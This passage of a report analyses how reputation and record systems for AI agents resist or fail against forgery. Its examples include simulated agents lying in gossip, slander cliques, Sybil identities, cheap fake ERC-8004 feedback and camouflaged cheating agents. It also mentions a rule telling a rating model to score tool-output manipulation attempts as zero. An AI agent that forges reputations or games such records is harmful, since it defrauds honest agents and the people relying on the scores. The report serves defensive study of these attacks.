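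*Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn by trial and error from the payoffs they receive. In its method, COOPER, each agent gives every other agent a score between −1 and 1 and shares its scores with its neighbours in a network. The agents learn both how to update the scores and how to act on them, without being given a definition of a good reputation.

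In the main experiments by Song and colleagues, agents shared their scores truthfully. Ten agents playing a donation game reached a cooperation rate of 0.726 in a network where a few agents had many neighbours. When the researchers let agents manipulate the scores they shared, the rate fell to 0.47. They call this experiment preliminary and give little detail about how the agents lied.

Other changes to the same set-up did as much damage, even though nobody lied:

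| Change from the main experiment | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.726 |
| Agents start with low opinions of everyone | 0.56 |
| Agents start with random opinions | 0.48 |
| **Agents can manipulate the scores they share** | **0.47** |
| 30 agents instead of 10 | 0.398 |
| Agents start with high opinions of everyone | 0.38 |
| 60 agents instead of 10 | 0.336 |

The fall to 0.47 is therefore evidence that strategic gossip harms these agents, but also that their cooperation is fragile in general. It is also unclear what counts as a lie here. In one version, where every agent could gossip with every other, agents learned to lower a partner's score after the partner cooperated and raise it after the partner defected, and they ended up alternating between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. A score in such a system does not show whether conduct was good or bad, so a manipulated score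 is not quite a false accusation.

COOPER's agents could check gossip against their own experience, since each pair met about five times in an episode. This ability seems to matter a great deal, because cooperation did not emerge when Song and colleagues removed the part of the system that learns from an agent's own meetings and left only gossip.

### Gossip Agents: wide sharing without lies

Wu and Silva (2026) used the payoffs of the running example in *Gossip Agents*. Fifteen learning agents split into random groups of five each round, and each chose one action to play against the other four. An agent's opinion of another rose when it saw the other cooperate and fell when the other defected while the agent itself cooperated. Agents then averaged their opinions with those of others within a set distance. Agents cooperated in about 95% of rounds with reputations and learned to defect without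 them. How far opinions travelled made little difference, perhaps because each agent saw four others directly in every round.

The 95% figure is weaker evidence for indirect reciprocity than it looks, because Wu and Silva added each agent's reputation, between −1 and 1, to its reward. Among cooperators, an agent that always cooperates gets 2 + 1 = 3, while one that always defects gets 3 − 1 = 2. Cooperation is therefore the better choice even if no partner ever responds to a bad reputation.

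Wider sharing mattered more in Harvest, a game in which ten agents gather apples that stop growing back if they pick a patch bare. Agents can temporarily remove one another from play. Reputation raised the average return from roughly 50 to over 110. Sharing opinions with everyone gave the highest return and directed punishment most accurately at agents with bad reputations, but it produced the least equal outcome. Wu and Silva suggest that an agent with a bad reputation may have struggled to recover once everyone knew about it.

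An honest agent with a forged bad reputation would face the same difficulty. Wu and Silva assume truthful gossip and leave lying to future work, but the averaging rule suggests how much harm one liar could do. Suppose all 14 others in the prisoner's dilemma share their opinions of an agent that always cooperates, and one of them reports −1 every round. Without new observations, the others' opinion would fall from 1 to 0 in about ten rounds and keep falling. With new observations, it settles at about 0.3 if agents give each one a weight of one half. If the weight is only one tenth, it settles at about −0.5, so a single persistent liar could give a cooperative agent a bad reputation.

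### Why the findings differ

ALIGN seems robust to false gossip, while agents in the model of Számadó and colleagues almost always stopped cooperating. This is probably mainly because some agents in that model lied every time they gossiped, whereas ALIGN's agents could lie but none was set to do so systematically. ALIGN's recipients had no rivals to harm and would never meet the donor again, so they had little to gain by lying and seldom accused cooperators falsely. When donors could report on themselves, some of the models in that role did have a motive to lie, and several lied often.

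The payoffs also differ. ALIGN's donors gave up 1 point to provide 5, so g was 0.25, while COOPER's gave up 0.3 to provide 0.5, so g was 1.5. If agents stay a very long time and every real defection reaches the record, the simpler condition holds for false-mark rates up to 1/(1 + g), which is 80% with ALIGN's payoffs and 40% with COOPER's. These figures are only a rough guide, because neither system has agents shun a partner for good after one mark, but they suggest that ALIGN's game was a much easier test.

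A researcher could easily run a harder test by instructing one of ALIGN's nine agents to accuse every donor it meets. Each of the other eight has an even chance of being the donor when it meets the accuser, so about half of them would carry a false accusation by the end. If later donors still helped them, those donors would be weighing one bad report against several good ones. Raising the number of accusers to two or three, and lowering the benefit from 5 to 2, would show when this weighing stops protecting the falsely accused agents.

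## How record systems for AI agents resist forgery

Most of the forgeries in the previous section work because nothing ties an entry to its author, to a real trade or to the entries around it. Engineers have a different tool for creating each link, but each tool still leaves a way to cheat.

### Signatures, receipts and logs

A digital signature ties an entry to its author. Each agent keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. It signs its entries with the secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one. This stops a cheat from writing praise in its victim's name or altering the victim's complaint. But an agent can still sign a false accusation against another. The signature proves only who wrote the accusation, so readers still have to decide whether to believe it.

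A receipt that both parties sign ties an entry to a meeting. Agent B cannot invent a trade with agent A, because B lacks A's signature. But A will not sign a receipt stating that it cheated. If a record system accepts only joint receipts, the detection rate q falls to zero and agents always gain by cheating.

Agents can get around this by signing twice, once before the trade and once when both are satisfied. If a trade is opened but never closed, readers of the record can tell that something went wrong, but not whose fault it was. If they blame both agents, every cheat gets a mark, but so does an honest agent whose partner cheats or refuses to sign the second time. By the calculation in the previous section, cooperation in the running example survives if this happens in fewer than about a fifth of an honest agent's meetings. An agent could also refuse to sign just to hurt a rival. It would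 get a mark too, but that matters little if it can discard its name.

A numbered, append-only log makes deletions detectable. Each entry includes a hash of the previous entry, a short code computed from its text that changes if anyone alters even one character. If someone removes entry 17, the hash in entry 18 no longer matches the entry before it. Someone could hide this mismatch by rewriting all the later entries, but a reader that had noted the latest hash would still detect the change. The log therefore makes gaps visible, which restores punishment in Pei's analysis of erased records.

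A log cannot show events that nobody entered. It also preserves a false accusation as reliably as a true one, so the accused can only add a reply. And a dishonest keeper can show different versions to different readers, who will notice only if they compare hashes.

### Weighing reports by who makes them

EigenTrust is a well-known method for deciding whose reports to believe. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed it for file-sharing networks in which some users spread fake files. Each agent divides one unit of trust among the partners that have served it well. If c_ij is the share that agent i gives to agent j, then j's trust value is

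t_j = Σ c_ij t_i, summed over all agents i.

An agent's trust value depends on other agents' opinions of it, and each opinion counts in proportion to the trust value of the agent giving it. This definition is circular, but a computer can start with equal values and repeat the calculation until they settle. If no agent trusts a liar, its trust value is zero and its reports have no effect, however many it files.

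Cliques can exploit this. Suppose C and D are honest, and X and Y are cheats. D gives all its trust to C. C gives 90% to D and 10% to X, because X once served it well. X and Y give all their trust to each other. Each repetition moves some trust from C to the cheats, and none comes back, so the cheats end up with all of it.

EigenTrust limits the damage by returning a fixed share of trust to a few agents chosen in advance. If that share is 20% and C is the chosen agent, the cheats, X and Y, end up with 19% of the trust. That is still more than the 4% they would have if X gave its trust to C instead. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues report that EigenTrust is very effective against three kinds of attack by malicious coalitions but performs poorly against one that combines two kinds of malicious peers. Dividing the work can help attackers because one agent, like X, can earn trust through good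 service and pass it to another, like Y, which is free to cheat.

### Many false identities

A single owner may be able to create all the members of a clique instead of recruiting them. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (2005) that no symmetric reputation measure can withstand it. A measure is symmetric, as Traupman explains, if relabelling the agents leaves reputations unchanged. Reputations then depend only on the pattern of reports, and no agent has a special role.

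The proof uses a market of 100 agents in which one agent, A, creates 100 false identities, one for each agent, and has them file the same reports about one another that the real agents filed. Because the real and false halves of the market now have identical patterns of reports, a symmetric measure must give the copy of the best-regarded agent, which A controls, the same reputation as the original. The result applies to simple counts, averages and the version of EigenTrust without specially chosen agents.

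A trust measure that resists fake identities has to start from a particular agent's point of view. Cheng and Friedman describe such measures based on paths and flows of trust. Suppose C trusts B with up to 3 points, and B trusts A with up to 2. Then at most 2 points of trust can flow from C to A. If A creates a thousand identities that all vouch for it, the limit stays at 2, because trust from C can reach them only through A. *AgentValve* applies a limit of this kind to payments between agents.

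In 2011, Seuken and Parkes argued that reputation mechanisms that meet three requirements cannot prevent the most profitable Sybil attacks. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues show that this conclusion does not hold under a more rigorous definition of the attacker's gain.

When trust is calculated from each agent's own point of view, C and D may trust A to different degrees. Stern judging and most of the other leading eight rules failed under such private opinions. A newcomer that nobody vouches for also gets no trust. EigenTrust with chosen agents avoids the disagreement by giving everyone the same trust values, but somebody has to choose those agents.

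Another approach is to require deposits, which makes identities expensive. In the Ethereum Magicians forum thread *ERC-8004*, a participant proposes that each agent stake an amount that rises with the value of the tasks it may accept. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) would also confiscate the stake of any agent caught filing dishonest reports and exclude that agent from later work.

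A deposit can deter an agent that will never trade again. If an agent forfeits a deposit of d with probability q when it cheats and p when it cooperates, cheating does not pay in the running example as long as

(q − p)d ≥ 1.

If cheaters lose their deposit 50% of the time and honest agents lose theirs to false accusations 5% of the time, the deposit must be at least 2.2 points to deter cheating, and honest agents lose an average of 0.11 points per trade. An attacker with many identities has to tie up a deposit for each one, but gets the deposits back if nobody catches the cheating. Deposits therefore work only if someone can determine which agent cheated.

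### The record keeper as an institution

Merchants at medieval trade fairs faced the same problem, since they often dealt with strangers from distant towns. Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, modelled how a private judge, the law merchant, could help by keeping a record. In their model, each meeting goes as follows:

1. Each trader can pay the judge a fee to learn whether its partner has an unpaid judgment.
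2. The two traders play a prisoner's dilemma.
3. A trader that paid the fee and was cheated can pay to bring a complaint, and the judge orders the cheat to compensate it.
4. The cheat pays or refuses. The judge records only refusals.

Traders cooperate if both have paid the fee and neither has an unpaid judgment. Suppose the fee is 0.1 points in the running example. Compensation must be at least 1 point, or cheating would still be profitable. A cheat that refuses to pay compensation loses the benefit of trade, 0.9 points after the fee, in each later round. If four more rounds are expected, the loss is 3.6 points. Any compensation between 1 and 3.6 points therefore deters cheating and is worth paying, provided it covers the victim's cost of complaining.

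This arrangement also gives agents a reason to look up records and report cheats, which many earlier models lacked. A trader that skips the lookup cannot complain later, so its partner will cheat it. A victim that complains gets compensation. Honest traders pay only the lookup fee, and an agent that cheats by mistake can pay the judgment and keep its good standing. The arrangement works only if the judge can establish who cheated.

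The judge also has to be honest. It could take money from a cheat to hide an unpaid judgment, or threaten to report a false one unless an honest trader pays. A clean record is worth 3.6 points to the trader, who might pay nearly that much for it. If honest traders and cheats pay the same amount, a clean record no longer rewards honesty.

Milgrom and colleagues found that the prospect of losing future fees can keep such a judge honest, though this depends on the size of the loss. If only the threatened trader stops paying, the judge loses about 0.4 points in fees, far less than the bribe. If 100 traders hear of the demand and all leave, it loses 40. A record keeper is therefore easier to trust when it has many customers, takes a small fee from each, and cannot keep its misconduct secret.

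A blockchain, a log that many computers maintain jointly, makes it hard for a single keeper to alter or delete entries, but it cannot establish whether an entry is true, such as a claim that goods arrived. The services that turn entries into scores also gain some power over how agents are judged, because they choose which reviewers to count.

### ERC-8004

ERC-8004, the proposed standard for agent registries on Ethereum, combines several of these defences. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis published the first draft, *ERC-8004*, in August 2025. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, sets out three registries, for identity, reputation and validation.

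The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token that points to a file describing what the agent does and how to reach it. The owner can transfer the token, so a cheat may be able to buy an agent with a good record. Even without a sale, the agent behind the token can change. A developer in the forum thread *ERC-8004* objected that the language model an agent runs on is not part of the agent's signature, although different models can behave very differently. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) go further in *Dissociative Identity*, arguing that language-model agents lack the grounding that reputation mechanisms need.

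The reputation registry stores scores from clients. In the later draft, an agent that accepts a task is expected to sign a permit for the client to rate it. The permit names the client, limits how many ratings it can leave and expires on a set date. This stops strangers from leaving false accusations, but the agent can refuse a permit to a real client or issue permits to false identities of its own. According to Ethereum, permits only partly prevent spam because of these false identities. The deployed registries dropped the permit requirement. According to documentation by the infrastructure company QuickNode (2026), anyone with a wallet can leave feedback, except the agent's owner and approved operators. A dishonest agent can therefore no longer block ratings from clients it has cheated, but strangers can leave false accusations, and an owner can still praise its own agent from a second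 wallet.

Clients can withdraw their feedback, but the registry marks the entry as withdrawn instead of deleting it. If seller A refunds buyer B in return for withdrawing a complaint, careful readers can still see that B complained. Anyone can attach a response to an entry, for instance to show that A gave a refund. Longer evidence is kept in files outside the blockchain, which stores only a hash of each file. Readers can use the hash to detect changes to a file, but they cannot use it to recover the file if its host deletes it.

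The validation registry is the only one of the three meant to test whether the work was good. An agent asks a validator to check its work, and the validator returns a score from 0 to 100. The validator might repeat the computation with its own money at stake, or check a cryptographic proof. These methods are better suited to checking a calculation than to checking whether a parcel arrived.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, measured how people used the registries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found no confirmed deployment of the validation registry on any of the three main networks. The other two registries held more than 170,000 agents and 150,000 pieces of feedback.

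| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid registration file and a service endpoint | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated false identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents whose displayed reputation these reviewers affected | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once theirs is removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
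| Median fee for a feedback entry | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

At these prices, the five accusations needed to ruin an honest rival under a threshold of K = 5 would cost about 28 cents on Ethereum and between one and two cents on Base. Some of the flagged reviewers may be genuine, since Xiong and colleagues inferred coordination from behaviour. But they also found, without relying on the flags, that more than 98% of feedback entries contained neither a declared payment proof nor a link to a task.

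Requiring proof of payment would not be enough to prevent forged records, because an owner could pay its own agent from another wallet and lose only the transaction fees. The proof would also have to show that the payer and the agent belong to different owners.

The scores are also hard to combine because reviewers can label them as uptime, success rate or anything else. Xiong and colleagues note that the values are not comparable and that a single entry can move the overall score. In a forum discussion titled *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, one participant says that most of the feedback comes from ordinary wallets rather than agents. Another wonders whether agents evaluate one another elsewhere and record only some of those evaluations on Ethereum.

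### Cairn

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service that keeps a shared record of how well tools, data sources and agents perform. An agent looks up a resource before using it and rates it afterwards, from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless). Cairn stores the ratings in an append-only log. A rater can give its rating less weight, for example a weight of 0.5 if it inspected a tool without using it.

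For each resource, Cairn keeps two numbers, α for good evidence and β for bad, which both start at 1. A rating of s with weight w adds ws to α and w(1 − s) to β. Whatever either number has above 1 halves every three days. Cairn then computes

μ = α/(α + β), n = α + β − 2, c = n/(n + 3), score = cμ + (1 − c)/2.

Here μ is the average rating adjusted for the starting values, n is the amount of evidence remaining, and c is the confidence in it. With no evidence, the score is 0.5. A single worst rating makes β equal to 2, so μ is 1/3, c is 1/4, and the score falls only to 0.458. The next table shows what happens to a new resource that gets ten ratings at once and then no more.

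| Days since the ratings | Score after ten ratings of 1 | Score after ten ratings of 0 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.29 |

Agents have to keep performing well to keep a good score. Scores recover quickly, which helps honest agents that have been falsely accused but also helps cheats. An owner with several agents loses little by resting one for nine days while its score recovers, and an agent that takes a new name gets a score of 0.5 immediately.

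Cairn does not recommend resources with confidence below 0.3, so newcomers face a version of the dues that Friedman and Resnick described. These dues are easy to fake, because two false ratings of 1 give a new agent a score of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.4. Protection against forgery therefore depends on how hard it is to obtain the access keys that Cairn requires from raters.

Chard and colleagues tested the scoring in simulations where agents chose partners, received correct or wrong answers and then rated one another. (They used 5 instead of 3 in the formula for c.) Some agents always answered wrongly but rated truthfully. The researchers call them persistent liars, but in this report's terms they are closer to defectors than to forgers. Other agents gave every peer the worst rating, or formed cliques whose members praised one another and gave everyone else zero.

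Slander did almost no damage while the slanderers were in the minority. As they approached half of the population, Cairn began to classify nearly all honest agents as bad. Similarly, Cairn detected colluding cliques only while they were in the minority. The change is sudden because of the scoring formula. A score is above 0.5 exactly when α exceeds β, so an honest agent keeps a good score only while good evidence outweighs bad. With many ratings per agent, chance differences even out, and all honest agents fall below 0.5 at about the same share of slanderers.

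On all three blockchains that Xiong and colleagues measured, more than half of the reviewers showed signs of being false identities. If these reviewers each filed as many ratings as honest ones, Cairn's scoring would fail there too. Cairn needs another barrier to false identities. Chard and colleagues acknowledge that Sybil attacks, which rely on such identities, remain a fundamental threat.

In the camouflage test, agents answered correctly for a while and then always wrongly. Cairn detected 95% of them within the simulated period and the rest in longer runs. Once detected, a camouflaged agent received few requests until its bad ratings faded. It then got new requests until Cairn detected it again, so it could cheat a few partners in every cycle.

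How agents used the scores affected what Cairn could learn. The researchers measured detection with an F1 score, which is 1 if the system flags every liar and nobody else.

| How agents chose partners | F1 score for detecting liars |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.00 |
| With probability proportional to score | 0.94 |
| Only partners above a minimum score and confidence | 0.07 |

When the minimum rating was strict, nobody dealt with low-rated agents, so no new evidence against them arrived. The low F1 score means that a market that avoids every doubtful agent soon cannot tell a cheat from an agent with a few unlucky ratings. It does not necessarily mean that liars found more victims, since the same minimum kept partners away from them.

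Cairn also addresses the cost of reporting, which stopped most reports in Kamei and Nesterov's experiment. An add-on for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code uses a small language model to rate tool calls automatically. A malicious tool could try to influence the rating through the text it returns, so the add-on instructs the model to give any such attempt a zero. Agents can still miss reports when they search for them. When Chard and colleagues searched Cairn's live records by task, the right resource appeared among the first five results 65% of the time overall, but only 34% of the time if most of its ratings were negative. An agent that sees no warning in such a search should not conclude that a resource is safe.

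### Poor service and defection

A low score in Cairn can mean that an agent cheats, or that it is slow, expensive or not very capable. Chard and colleagues had a language model rate comments by 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. Agents in the lowest band scored 0.73 for good faith but 0.23 for the quality of their reasoning. Most of them evidently did poor work without trying to deceive anyone.

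Punishment deters only agents that could have acted otherwise. A buyer should avoid an incapable seller, but threatening to refuse later trades will not make that seller capable. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* points out that reliability also varies with the task. A good record for translating documents is therefore weak evidence that an agent will deliver goods that a buyer has already paid for.

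Service ratings also usually cover only one side of a trade. A buyer that falsely claims its order never arrived isn't rated, and a seller that refuses to serve this buyer may get a low rating for reliability. This is another case of the scoring dilemma, which causes less trouble where agents can decline a trade before it begins. Cairn's ratings therefore suit such markets better than ones where agents have to deal with whomever they meet.

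### Identifiers, proofs and privacy

False identities would be less useful if records followed the people and companies behind agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, by Alan Chan and colleagues, discusses three tools for this. Identity binding links an agent to a person or company that is legally responsible for it. Certification lets a third party vouch for claims about what the agent is or does. An agent identifier distinguishes one running agent from another and can include details of its identity binding and certifications. But none of these tools shows whether a report about a particular trade is true.

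Cryptographic proofs could help agents check some claims that rest on confidential records. *Trust infrastructure for AI agents*, from Britain's Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), gives the example of a supplier's agent dealing with a manufacturer's agent. The supplier's agent says that the supplier's production meets the specification, its carbon footprint is low and its finances are sound, but the records that would prove this are confidential. The centre plans to bind such data to its source and to build proofs that a claim follows from the data without revealing the data. The centre was announced in November 2026 and has a £2.4 million grant from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which is funding such centres under its *Scaling Trust call for proposals*.

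CCTI hypothesizes that such proofs will let agents reach agreements they otherwise could not, but has not reported results. If the proofs work, they would make some false self-reports impossible. However, a proof can be no more accurate than the meter or accounts behind it. A supplier that proves it could deliver last month may also choose not to deliver next month, so buyers would still need a record of whether it kept its promises.

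Many of these defences require agents to reveal more about themselves. A receipt with proof of payment shows who paid whom. To excuse justified defection, a record has to show whom an agent dealt with and how those partners had behaved. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* points out that anyone can list all of a client's feedback in ERC-8004 and use it to infer the client's trading patterns. It also notes that the standard's defence against false identities depends on identifying reviewers.

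With the single pseudonym per market that Friedman and Resnick proposed, readers could count distinct reviewers without learning who they are. But to check how a reviewer had treated its own partners, readers would need the reviewer to keep the same pseudonym across trades, which would let anyone link those trades.
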